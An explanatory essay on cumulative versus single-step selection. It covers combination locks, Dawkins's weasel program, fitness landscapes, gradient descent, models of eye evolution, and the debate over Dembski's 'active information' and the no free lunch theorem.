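# Cumulative and single-step selection: how far keeping partial progress can reach

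## Two kinds of search and the terms used to compare them

Cumulative selection is a search in which each round of variation and selection starts from what the last round kept. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the zoologist Richard Dawkins contrasted it with single-step selection, in which every try starts afresh. He wanted to explain how things as improbable as living bodies could exist without a designer. He argued that a long series of small improvements, each built on the one before, could produce them, whereas fresh tries never would have. He illustrated this with what people now call the weasel program, which breeds a line of *Hamlet* from random letters. Others have since applied the argument to the training of neural networks. Whether it holds there depends on details that are easier to see in a much smaller example, a combination lock.

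A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 settings, and only one opens it. If the lock gives no sign until it opens, a thief who works through the settings in order needs up to 10,000 trials, and about 5,000 on average. A thief who spins all four dials at random each time, without keeping track of what she has tried, needs 10,000 on average and is not guaranteed to finish. If the lock instead clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, a thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the next. Each dial takes at most ten trials, so the whole lock takes at most 40, and 22 on average.

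The gap widens quickly with longer locks, because each extra dial multiplies the silent search by ten but adds only ten trials to the other. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used a larger lock, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, to think about problem solving. If the safe is defective and gives cues, opening it takes about 500 trials, or about 50 for each dial, according to *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on Simon's essay. Without the defect, the safe has 100¹⁰ possible settings, and a burglar would have to try half of them on average, or 5 × 10¹⁹.

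With the silent lock, the thief can use only *single-step selection*. She draws complete candidates, keeps any that succeeds, and carries nothing over from one draw to the next. A thief who tries the combinations in order does carry over a list of failures, but this only halves her wait. The clicking lock allows *cumulative selection*, because she can keep a correct digit and search only for the rest. The click supplies *partial credit*, a score that rises even when a candidate is only partly right. The blog post *weasels clouds and biomorphs part i* (2009) describes an analogy Dawkins used for this in a 1987 BBC film, in which a bank safe opens a little at each correct number, far enough for someone to reach in and take some of the money.

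Partial credit helps a searcher only if she keeps it. If the thief hears two clicks and then spins all four dials again, she is back to an average of 10,000 trials. Simon's essay describes two watchmakers who differ in this way. Both build watches of a thousand parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus has to start the watch again after every call. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so he loses only the assembly he is working on when the phone rings.

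Small steps don't help without partial credit either. *Finding passwords by random walks* (2009) analyses a searcher at a perfect lock, which gives no click or other hint. At each step she picks a dial at random and turns it one notch up or down. Each setting is close to the last, but she can't tell whether she is getting closer to the combination. She therefore has no progress to keep, and no method of searching such a lock can beat trying each setting once.

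### Drawing more candidates

Making a large number of independent draws is not equivalent to building on earlier ones. A thousand thieves, each with a copy of the silent lock, would cut the expected wait a thousandfold, but adding three dials to the lock would restore the original wait. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the general rule that N independent searchers divide the waiting time by N, while the waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the target. With a 26-letter alphabet, a billion random trials can be expected to find one particular string of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion trials each can be expected to find one of about twelve.

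Picking the best of many draws is still single-step selection, even if the score gives partial credit. For example, if a lock has ten dials and a display that shows how many digits are correct, the best of a hundred random settings will typically have four digits right, and the best of ten thousand will typically have six. Trying a hundred times as many settings adds only two correct digits, and the next batch starts from scratch. A thief who can hear when each dial is correct, and then leaves it alone, can open the same lock in at most a hundred trials.

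### Sieves, clouds and inheritance

Selection is common in nature outside living things, and most of it is single-step. Dawkins's example is a pebbly beach, where waves move large and small stones differently and so leave them in separate bands. The simplest case he can think of is a hole, which lets through only what is smaller than itself. People have long used this principle in sieves. Dawkins compares creating order with a sieve to opening a lock with a single dial, which anyone can do by luck, whereas producing a living body would be like opening a lock with an almost uncountable number of dials.

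Cumulative selection requires something to make new variants from the survivors of each round, so that the next round contains candidates that did not exist before. A stack of sieves, each with a finer mesh than the one above, shouldn't count, although it fits a literal reading of Dawkins's description of cumulative selection as a process in which the results of one sieving go into the next. If someone pours gravel in at the top, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but all of them were in the gravel at the start. Sieving can never produce anything better than the best item it started with. The philosopher Karen Neander called this device a progressive sieve, and Arthur excludes it from cumulative selection because it merely "filters a fixed population".

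The new variants also have to resemble what they came from. In Dawkins's example, the wind sometimes shapes a cloud like a weasel, and clouds have offspring in the loose sense that they break up into smaller clouds. But those smaller clouds are no more like weasels than any other cloud is, so the chance resemblance disappears with the original cloud.

Biologists usually call these requirements variation, inheritance and selection. In a population of finches, beaks differ in length (variation). Chicks tend to have beaks like their parents' (inheritance). Where long beaks reach more food, long-beaked birds leave more chicks (selection), and the next generation has longer beaks on average. Copying errors in the genes, or mutations, then produce new differences around the new average. Mutations are random in the sense that they do not arise because the bird needs them, but selection makes which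 ones spread far from random. Copying has to be accurate but not perfect, because with no errors there is nothing new to select, and with too many, each gain is lost before later changes can build on it.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the best-known version of this recipe in 1970, in terms of individuals in a population that survive and reproduce. Arthur argues that a population isn't necessary. He instead requires that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that the system has a memory, meaning that a state lasts about as long as the states it recently came from. Random guessing meets the first two conditions but not the third. A single lock whose dials a thief is turning can meet all three, though it has no offspring or rivals. This wider definition will matter for neural networks, because training usually alters a single network again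 and again.

### Landscapes, peaks and paths

A clicking lock is easy to search because a correct digit is correct whatever the other dials show. With genes, whether a change helps often depends on the organism's other genes. Biologists describe this dependence using a *fitness landscape*, an idea Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from genotypes to fitness. A genotype is an organism's particular sequence of genetic letters, and fitness is, roughly, how well organisms with that sequence survive and reproduce. Two genotypes are *neighbours* if they differ at only one site, so that a single mutation turns one into the other. If we picture fitness as height, evolution by small improvements is a climb.

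Two sites, each with two possible letters, 0 and 1, are enough to show what can go wrong. There are four genotypes, 00, 10, 01 and 11, and each has two neighbours that are one mutation away. A single mutation turns 00 into 10 or 01, and a second can turn either of those into 11. Here are three landscapes on these four genotypes, with invented fitness values.

| Landscape | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Uphill routes from 00 to 11 |
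|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| One route blocked | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Two peaks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

On the smooth landscape, each mutation raises fitness whether or not the other is present, so the order doesn't matter. On the next landscape, mutating the first site lowers fitness if it happens first but raises it if it happens second. Geneticists call this dependence *sign epistasis*. The best genotype can still be reached through 01. On the last landscape, either mutation alone lowers fitness, but the two together raise it. This makes 00 a *local peak*, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours but not the fittest of all.

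An *adaptive walk* is a series of single mutations, each of which raises fitness, ending at a peak. It models evolution under strong selection and rare mutation, when each new mutation either takes over the whole population or vanishes before the next one arises. Walks from the same starting point can end at different peaks. On the two-peaked landscape, a population at 01 has two fitter neighbours, 00 and 11. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish a random adaptive walk, which picks any fitter neighbour with equal chance and so ends at 00 half the time, from a greedy walk, which always takes the fittest neighbour and so goes to 11. The greedy walk reaches the higher peak here, but because it considers only one mutation at a time, it can easily end at the lower of two peaks on a larger landscape.

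An *accessible path* is a mutational route along which fitness never falls. Definitions vary slightly, which can change the number of accessible paths counted in a landscape. Srivastava and colleagues require fitness to rise at every step, but they note that work on the link between genes and bodily traits also allows neutral steps, which leave fitness unchanged. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) requires both that fitness rise at every step and that the path use the fewest possible mutations.

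The locks can be described in the same way, with settings in place of genotypes and neighbouring settings differing on one dial. If height is the number of correct digits, the clicking lock is a smooth hill. Every wrong setting has a higher neighbour, so any adaptive walk ends at the setting that opens the lock. The silent lock is a plain of 9,999 settings at height zero with a single spike. Fitness never falls on a walk across the plain, so by the looser definition every setting has an accessible path to the spike. But a path helps the search only if differences in score show which way to go, and the plain has none, so a thief who wanders over it does no better than one who guesses.

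### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by a long series of simple arithmetical operations. The operations depend on adjustable numbers, the network's *parameters*, of which a large language model has billions or more. At the start of training these numbers are random and the output is worthless. The *loss* is the number that measures the network's error on a set of examples, and training lowers it. For a language model the loss is high when the network has given a low probability to the word that really came next. *Gradient descent* lowers it by repeated small changes to all the parameters at once, in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Calculus supplies that direction, the reverse of the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise with each parameter. In symbols,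 one step is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. With η = 0.1 the step moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step starts from 0.6 and brings the loss to about 3.69.

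Each step starts where the last one stopped, and the loss falls as the network becomes less wrong, even if it is still wrong. This looks much like the thief at the clicking lock, although the step doesn't produce random variants and pick among them. Because low loss is good, the landscape is upside down, and the counterpart of a local peak is a *local minimum*, a point where every small change raises the loss even though a lower point exists elsewhere. The counterpart of single-step selection is to draw every parameter at random, test the finished network, and draw them all again if it fails. The question is under what conditions keeping partial progress reaches results that such sampling cannot, and whether neural network training meets those conditions.

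## The weasel program and the case that keeping small gains reaches improbable results

The astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the chance origin of life to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747. Dawkins attributes a version of this comparison to "an eminent astronomer", whom he does not name. He accepts its point about chance, writing that cells thrown together at random for a billion years would never form something that could fly, swim or run. But he denies that Darwin's theory involves such random assembly.

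Improbability alone doesn't call for a special explanation. The odds against producing exactly the same scrap heap twice are about as long as the odds against assembling an airliner by chance. But we can say in advance what an airliner has to do, and almost no arrangement of its parts will do it. The same is true of living things, which have to survive and reproduce. Dawkins illustrates the odds with haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood. One of its four chains has 146 links, each of which can be any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20¹⁴⁶ possible chains, or about 10¹⁹⁰. Critics of Darwin had used calculations like this one against him. Dawkins accepts the arithmetic but says it applies only to single-step selection. He wrote the weasel program to let readers compare single-step and cumulative selection on the same problem.

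### Breeding a line of *Hamlet*

The task is to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which is 28 characters including spaces, on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. Dawkins gave the job first to his eleven-month-old daughter and then to a computer that typed at random. A random phrase has a 1 in 27 chance of being right at any one place, so it has a 1 in 27²⁸ chance of being right at all 28. Typing the line would take about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ random phrases on average.

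He then changed the program so that it bred phrases instead of drawing each one afresh. It works like this:

1. Fill the 28 places with random letters and spaces.
2. Copy the phrase repeatedly, with some chance of an error at each character.
3. Compare every copy with the target line and choose the one that resembles it most, however slight the resemblance.
4. Go back to step 2 with the chosen copy, and stop when a copy matches the target.

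Dawkins does not say how many copies he made in each generation or how often errors occurred. In his first run, the phrase selected from the first round of copies had 4 characters right. It had 11 right after 10 generations and 20 right after 20 generations, when the phrase was MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL. Progress then slowed, with 24 right after 30 generations and 27 after 40, and the program reached the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run lasted about half an hour, and when Dawkins rewrote the program in a faster language it took 11 seconds. He estimates that the same computer would need about 10³⁰ years to find the line by single-step selection.

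Dawkins warns that the program is misleading in one important way, because it judges each phrase by its resemblance to a distant target and evolution has no such target. In nature the criterion is always short-term, either survival or success in reproducing, and what later looks like progress towards a goal is a by-product of many generations of short-term selection. He therefore wrote a second program, which draws branching figures controlled by nine "genes" and has no stored target picture.

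The weasel program also begins with a working copier. In *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, the philosopher Dallas Willard objects that natural selection can do nothing until there is already a good deal of order and some kind of life. Dawkins concedes this later in his book, where he says we have to postulate "a single-step chance event in the origin of cumulative selection itself" and speculates that clay minerals might have been the first things able to start the process. His argument is therefore about what happens once copying exists, and it still requires some luck for copying to begin.

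### How long each kind of search takes

The running times of the weasel program depend on details that Dawkins left out, so Arthur works with a simpler version that he can solve exactly or nearly exactly. He calls it the lottery model, after Neander's example of someone trying to match a winning ticket of seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. The player has only one ticket, and in each round keeps the correct numbers and redraws the rest.

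Let L be the length of the target, b the number of symbols, and p the chance that a wrong place becomes correct in a given round. If the player redraws the symbol in every wrong place each round, p is 1/b. For the weasel line, L is 28, b is 27 and p is 1/27.

A blind search redraws everything each time, so each draw has a 1/b^L chance of success. The average number of draws needed is one divided by that chance, or b^L, which gives the 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ above.

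Now suppose that the player can keep correct letters but has to find them in order, from left to right. The first letter takes 1/p rounds on average, which is 27. Each later letter also needs 27 tries on average, but it gets the first of them in the same round in which the letter before it came right, so it adds only 26 rounds. The total is

1/p + (L − 1)(1/p − 1) = L/p − (L − 1),

or 27 + 27 × 26 = 729 rounds.

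If the letters can come right in any order, the player makes progress on all of them at once. When d letters are still wrong, the chance that one of them comes right in the next round is roughly dp, so the wait for the next correct letter is about 1/(dp). Adding up these waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives

(1/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) ≈ (ln L + 0.577)/p.

For the weasel line, the formula gives 105.6 rounds, slightly above the exact average of 104.6. The last letter takes 27 of these rounds, because by then only one place in the line can still improve. Dawkins's runs slowed near the end for the same reason.

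The three searches differ most in how they respond to a longer target.

| Length of target | Blind search (draws) | Fixed order (rounds) | Any order (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 365 | 87 |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 729 | 105 |
| 56 | 1.4 × 10⁸⁰ | 1,457 | 123 |

Doubling the length of the target phrase squares the time a blind search takes. It roughly doubles the time if the letters must be found in a fixed order, and adds only about 18 rounds if they can be found in any order.

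Arthur includes the fixed order because biology may not allow every intermediate. He illustrates this with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed, four changes are enough: HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL. If every step has to be an English word, the player can go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, which takes five changes and alters the third letter twice. The English words stand for organisms that can live. The fixed-order formula covers the case with exactly one viable route, and Arthur expects real cases to lie somewhere between the two formulas. But both formulas assume that a viable route exists. In the word game there might be none, or only a very long one, and then neither formula applies.

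The formula for blind search also explains why a billion searchers with a billion draws each can expect to match only about twelve letters. The longest string that T draws can be expected to match has log T / log b letters. Here T is 10¹⁸, and 18 divided by 1.43, the logarithm of 27, is 12.6. Matching all 28 letters would take about 10²² times as many draws. Arthur uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that, with so many planets, one whose living things keep its climate stable might have arisen by luck. The Milky Way has roughly 10¹² stars, and one draw for each star would match a string of about eight letters. In Arthur's simulations, many blind draws can beat a single search that keeps its gains when the target is very short, but the single search always does better as the target gets longer.

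### Whether the program locked correct letters in place

The player in the lottery model never loses a correct number. This rule, which permanently fixes each correct element once it is found, is called *latching*. William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that some features of living things are the work of an intelligent cause), attributed the same rule to Dawkins for fifteen years. Glenn Branch traces this history in *Weaseling It Right At Last*, written for the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution.

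In a 1999 essay, Dembski described a program that randomly changes every letter of a single phrase, keeps any letter that matches the target, and then changes only the rest. He repeated the description in a 2000 conference paper and in his book *No Free Lunch*. Wesley Elsberry wrote to him in October 2000 to ask where he had found these steps, since nothing like them appears in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Elsberry reprinted the email in *Today is a Fine Day for a Woollen Kettle* (2007) and added that he had checked with Dawkins that no other edition contained the steps.

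His email also raised a counting problem. Dembski had written that evolution needs about 40 tries where pure chance needs 10⁴⁰, but the 40 are generations, and each generation tests many phrases. If there were 100 copies in each generation, Dawkins's first run would have tested about 4,300 phrases. The comparison should count phrases on both sides, and it still overwhelmingly favours cumulative selection when it does.

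Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks repeated the mistake in a 2009 journal article, which described characters as "ratcheted into place". Elsberry (2009) complained in *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* that he had already told both men about it. Dembski described the program correctly in his 2014 book, *Being as Communion*, using his own figures of 100 copies per generation and a 5% chance of error at each character. He also printed a sample run in which a correct A in the 25th place turns into an I in the next generation, which could not happen if the program latched correct characters. According to NCSE, he did not acknowledge the earlier errors.

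The phrases that Dawkins printed can't settle on their own whether his program latched correct letters. He printed only every tenth generation, and no letter that is correct in one printed phrase is wrong in the next. A latching program would produce this pattern, but a program that picks the best of many copies often would too, because copies that have lost a correct letter are seldom the best. The running times are better evidence. The program in Dembski's early description is the lottery model with letters found in any order, and it takes about 105 rounds on average. It would finish within 43 rounds in fewer than one run in 300, but Dawkins's program did so in two runs out of three.

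Branch thinks little of substance depends on the point, and he is right about speed, since both programs find the line quickly. Supporters of evolution also use the latching version. Arthur sets the rate at which correct letters are lost to zero when he fits Dawkins's example into his model. Dembski's main complaint, which he and Marks later measured as "active information", is that the target supplies the answer, which would apply to either program.

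A latching program, however, needs to check which individual letters are right, while Dawkins's program uses only the total score of each copy. In this respect Dawkins's program is closer to nature, where an organism survives or dies as a whole rather than gene by gene.

### Keeping gains when copying can destroy them

Without latching, a copying error can spoil a correct letter as easily as change a wrong one. The gains last only because the program selects among many copies. To see how well this works, we can calculate how long the last letter takes using Dembski's figures of 100 copies and a 5% chance that each character is redrawn from the 27 symbols.

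Suppose 27 letters are right and one is wrong. In each copy, the wrong letter has a chance of 0.05 × 1/27, or about 0.00185, of being corrected. Each correct letter has a chance of 1 − 0.05 × 26/27, or about 0.952, of staying correct, because a redraw occasionally picks the same letter again. The chance that all 27 stay correct is 0.952^27, or about 0.26. A copy's chance of completing the line is therefore 0.00185 × 0.26, or roughly 1 in 2,050. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.048, so the last letter takes about 21 generations on average.

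About 26 of the 100 copies keep all 27 correct letters, and the rest lose at least one. The phrase still hardly ever slips back before it improves, because a single intact copy is enough to preserve the progress.

This protection fails if errors are too common. At a redraw rate of about 16% per character, on average only one copy in 100 keeps all 27 correct letters. At 30%, such a copy appears only about once in a hundred generations, so nearly every generation starts from a worse phrase than the one before. The phrase gets worse until gains and losses balance, well short of the target. A search's *error threshold* is the rate above which it can no longer keep its gains.

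Arthur calculates a threshold for the lottery model, where there are no other copies to choose from. The ticket keeps its gains only because the player redraws correct letters less often than wrong ones. Suppose the player redraws every wrong letter in each round and each correct letter with probability ν. In the long run, gains and losses balance when the fraction of correct letters is 1/(1 + 26ν). For all 28 letters to be correct at once with any regularity, this fraction has to be at least about 27/28, so ν can't be more than 1/(26 × 27), or 0.14%. A search that chooses among 100 copies can therefore tolerate an error rate more than thirty times as high as a single ticket can. A longer target lowers the threshold in both cases, because there are more correct letters to lose.

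### From letters to genes

*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) applies the any-order calculation to a whole genome to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time to produce the complexity we see. In the model, each letter of the word stands for a gene, and a correct letter is a better version of that gene than the one the population started with. In each round, every letter that is still wrong is guessed, and any that come right are kept.

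Wilf and Ewens consider a genome of 20,000 genes. A newborn human carries 100 to 200 new mutations, of which about five fall in genes or in the stretches of DNA that regulate them. A million births a year would therefore produce five million such mutations, or 250 for each gene. If one in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a given year, so they set the size of the alphabet at 40. Blind search would then need 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds, which is about 10 to the power 32,041 (Wilf and Ewens give the exponent as about 34,040, but 20,000 times the logarithm of 40 is about 32,041). A search that keeps its gains would need only about 390 rounds, or about 414 with a constant that their worked example leaves out.

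Wilf and Ewens say that people who argue evolution has not had enough time treat it as working "in series" when it works "in parallel". A population keeps a better gene for the eye when a better gene for the liver becomes established. This answers anyone who assumes that all the genes have to improve at once.

However, the figure of 390 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how long evolution takes. The 1 in 40 chance is per year, so 390 rounds would be about four centuries, far too short a time to replace every gene in a species like ours. The model leaves out the generations that a better gene needs to spread through the population and the many favourable mutations that die out by chance before they can spread, a gap that Wilf and Ewens acknowledge. The model also latches, and it treats each gene as an improvement whatever the other 19,999 are. In the terms introduced earlier, it has no epistasis,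 and its landscape is a single smooth hill. The result therefore shows that long odds against a complete genome are no objection if the genes can improve separately. The formula doesn't address whether they can, which is a question about biology.

### The eye

The eye is a harder test, because its parts have to work together. A critic may doubt that half an eye is any use, which would leave selection with no partial progress to keep. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, tried to answer this by working out a complete route from a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue to a camera-like eye, in which a lens focuses an image. The patch has a protective layer on top, a layer of receptor cells in the middle and a layer of pigment cells underneath. Throughout, selection favours whatever increases the spatial detail that the eye can detect.

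Each generation changes a length, a width or the density of a protein by only 0.005%, and the model keeps the changes that improve the image according to an optical calculation. At that rate, a single measurement takes about 14,000 generations to double. The whole route takes about 364,000 generations, enough for compounded changes of 0.005% to multiply a single length by about 80 million. For small animals that breed about once a year, the route would take a few hundred thousand years. Nilsson and Pelger describe this estimate as an upper limit and say that they chose pessimistic assumptions throughout.

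*The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article in a journal on teaching evolution, points out that this work is a theoretical model of eye evolution, although people sometimes describe it as a computer simulation. Nilsson and Pelger laid out a sequence of stages, calculated how well each one would form an image, and divided the total amount of change by an assumed rate. They did not simulate a population of animals mutating and competing. A later team built a web application that lets users vary the assumptions. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that the team's preliminary analyses support the original result, but notes that the model deals only with geometry, which may be a limitation.

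The estimate depends on selection favouring sharper vision without interruption, and on the animal being able to use the extra detail. It also explains little about how the first receptor cells arose, because they are there at the start. But it does answer the objection that half an eye would be useless. The weasel program assumes that a partly right result earns a better score, whereas optics gives reasons to expect that a partly formed eye is useful. Even without a lens, an animal with a slightly deeper cup of receptors can detect a little more about where light is coming from.

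### Whether selection explains the origin of a trait or only its spread

Even if cumulative selection works as described, some philosophers doubt that it explains why organisms have the traits they have. Elliott Sober argued that natural selection can explain why all or most humans have an opposable thumb, but not why any particular human has one. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, the auditions explain why everyone in it can sing, but not why Maria, a member, can, since she could already sing before she auditioned.

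Nanay (2005), in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, sets out two arguments that selection does not explain adaptation. The first is that selection only removes individuals that fail, and the survivors and their offspring would have had their traits anyway. The second is that selection happens to populations while adaptations belong to individuals, so an explanation at one level doesn't carry over to the other.

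Karen Neander replied in 1995 that these arguments overlook cumulative selection. The choir holds one audition and doesn't produce new singers, so its selection is single-step. When selection is repeated, what it keeps in one round affects what can arise in the next. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, each an improvement by itself, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. In a population with a million births per generation, if only one newborn in a million carries the first mutation, both will occur together about once in a million generations. If selection has already spread the first mutation to everyone, they will occur together about once per generation. The second mutation is as random as before, but selection has made it a million times more likely to occur in an animal that already has the first.

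Sober's side can accept all of this. Birch explains in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that, on Sober's view, selection may still explain why a type of trait appears in a population, but not why a given individual has it. The remaining dispute is partly about identity. If a particular person could not have existed with different parents and different genes, a different history of selection would have produced other people rather than given her different thumbs. If she could have existed with a different ancestry, selection among her ancestors may well be part of why she has the thumbs she has. Biologists don't need to take a position on this to calculate how genes spread, or how much sooner a combination of mutations will first appear in a population that keeps the early ones.

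## The objection that the target already contains the answer

The weasel program compares every phrase it breeds with METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* that Dawkins supplied before the first run. Critics say the program works only because it has this target. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare such selection to the children's game in which one player looks for a hidden object and another calls out "warmer" or "colder". The seeker finds the object quickly only because the other player already knows where it is. On this view, the program merely copies the line from one part of the computer's memory to another.

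Dawkins had already conceded that evolution has no distant target, but the objection applies to any scoring rule, even one without a stored phrase. Dembski and Marks argue that no search can be expected to beat chance unless it uses accurate knowledge of the problem. A safe-breaker, for example, might know that all the numbers in the combination are odd, or might hear the tumblers move. If she believes the numbers are odd when they are even, she will do worse than someone who guesses. They conclude that it is inappropriate to call evolutionary programs "creators of novel information", because whoever wrote the scoring rule put the information in.

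### Measuring the help in bits

Dembski and Marks measure this help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. Let p be the chance that a blind search succeeds, and q the chance that the search in question succeeds. The difficulty of the problem is −log₂ p bits, and the difficulty that remains for the better search is −log₂ q bits. The difference between them is the *active information*:

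I₊ = log₂(q/p).

Their example is a lock with five dials and a thief who has time for eight tries. There are 100,000 combinations, so her chance of opening it, p, is 8/100,000 and the difficulty is 13.6 bits, about the same as predicting 14 coin tosses. If she knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, so her chance, q, rises to 8/3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 5 bits. Each dial contributes one bit, because knowing that a digit is even halves the possibilities for it.

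A random phrase has a 1 in 27²⁸ chance of matching the weasel line, so the difficulty is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, compares about 10⁴⁰ blind tries with about 728 for one version of the program, close to the 729 rounds calculated earlier for finding the letters in order. The scoring rule supplies about 124 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 10⁴⁰ to 728. The other 9 bits or so come from the number of tries, since 728 blind draws are 728 times as likely to succeed as one, and log₂ 728 is about 9.5.

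The amount of active information hardly depends on whether the program latches correct letters. A latching search that takes 105 rounds has about 126 bits, and a search that tests 4,300 phrases without latching has about 121.

Dembski and Marks also show how much a searcher can learn from being told which letters are right. She can type a line of As, keep those that match, then do the same with Bs and so on through the alphabet. With 27 symbols, this identifies a phrase of any length in at most 26 guesses. A single overall score is less informative. Suppose a program flips one digit at a time in a string of 131 zeros and ones, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Starting with every digit wrong, it needs about 715 tries on average to get them all right, so it gains about 0.18 bits per try. No try could yield more than one bit, because its outcome is either yes or no.

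The objection is partly right about the weasel program. The program does contain the answer, so it isn't an example of a computer discovering something its programmer didn't know. But the comparison with blind search is still valid, because blind search also checks each phrase against the stored line.

The formula also doesn't show where the help came from. Suppose rain falls evenly on a valley, a stream covers 1/1,024 of the ground, and all the water runs down into it. A drop is then 1,024 times as likely to reach the stream as it would be if it stayed where it landed. By the formula, that is 10 bits of active information, all due to gravity and the slope of the ground. Dembski and Marks need a further argument to show that a helpful landscape requires a designer.

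### The no free lunch theorem

Dembski's argument relies on the *no free lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains the theorem in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006). It applies to a finite set of points, each of which is assigned a height from a finite set. Each possible way of assigning heights to all the points is a landscape. A search checks one point at a time, never repeats a point, and can use everything it has found so far to choose the next. Averaged over all possible landscapes, with each given equal weight, every search has the same chance of success after checking a given number of points.

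An example with three points shows why. The points are left, middle and right, and each has a height of 0, 1 or 2, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 landscapes. A searcher has two looks in which to find a point of height 2, and she starts on the left. In 9 of the 27 landscapes she finds a 2 there. In another 9 she finds a 1. The middle and the right each have height 2 in exactly 3 of those 9, so finding a 1 gives her no reason to prefer the nearer point. The same is true of the 9 landscapes in which she finds a 0. Whatever rule she uses to choose between the middle and the right, she succeeds in 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 of the 27.

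If neighbouring points never differ in height by more than 1, only 17 landscapes are possible, and a 0 on the left rules out a 2 in the middle. A searcher who skips to the right-hand point after finding a 0 succeeds in 8 of the 17, while one who always tries the middle next succeeds in 7. The advantage is small because there are only three points, but it shows that searches are no longer equal once the height of one point helps predict the height of another.

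Häggström shows that giving every landscape equal weight is the same as choosing the height of each point independently at random. In a 2005 draft of the same article, he compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack spread face down. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because the cards already turned over don't help you guess which of the rest is the ace.

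### Whether the theorem applies to evolution

Dembski used the theorem against Darwin in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. In Häggström's reconstruction, Dembski argues that if fitness is spread over genotypes at random, natural selection does no better than blind search and could never have produced complex organisms. If fitness isn't spread at random, Dembski concludes, someone must have arranged the landscape so that selection would succeed.

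Häggström's reply to the first half of this argument is that the real landscape is nothing like a random one, because similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness. On a random landscape, changing one letter of a genome would be as bad as replacing the entire genome with a random sequence, which would almost certainly not produce a living thing. Every newborn human carries new mutations, so none of us would be alive.

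Felsenstein makes the same point in *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007), an article for the National Center for Science Education. A step on a real mountainside takes a walker slightly up or down, or occasionally over a cliff. If the theorem's assumptions held, a step would take her to the altitude of a random spot on the globe. With genes it would be far worse, because almost every sequence has zero fitness. If one sequence in 10²⁰ works, examining 10,000 at random gives less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of finding one that does. It makes more sense to search near a sequence that already works.

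Although the theorem's average includes smooth landscapes, as a defender of Dembski could point out, random ones are so much more numerous that the smooth ones have practically no effect on it. Häggström illustrates this with 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genotypes, each pair far from the others. If we measured them all and found that neighbours nearly always had similar fitness, most people would expect the next pair to be similar too. But someone who gave every landscape equal weight would have to predict that the next pair would be no more alike in fitness than two genotypes picked at random, however many pairs had already matched.

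Dembski's book separately argues for what he calls a law of conservation of information, under which natural causes cannot increase the amount of *specified* information in a system. Specified information meets an independent requirement, such as looking like a flower or coding for a fit organism. Felsenstein tests the law on a black-and-white photograph of a flower, scrambling its pixels by a fixed rule. The scrambling loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. But the scrambled picture looks nothing like a flower, and unscrambling it restores the likeness, so a mechanical process can increase specified information. According to Felsenstein, Dembski's proof avoids this result by changing the requirement along the way, from "like a flower" to "like a flower when unscrambled". In evolution the requirement is high fitness, and it has to stay the same throughout.

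### Whether a helpful landscape needs a designer

Much of this dispute is about how to describe something both sides accept. Felsenstein is willing to grant that natural selection doesn't create information from nothing, but transfers it from the shape of the fitness landscape into the genotype. He points out that if a designer supplied the landscape, natural selection still produces the organisms. Dembski and Marks's argument would then support at most the view that God works through evolution, and would give no reason to think that anyone designed particular organisms.

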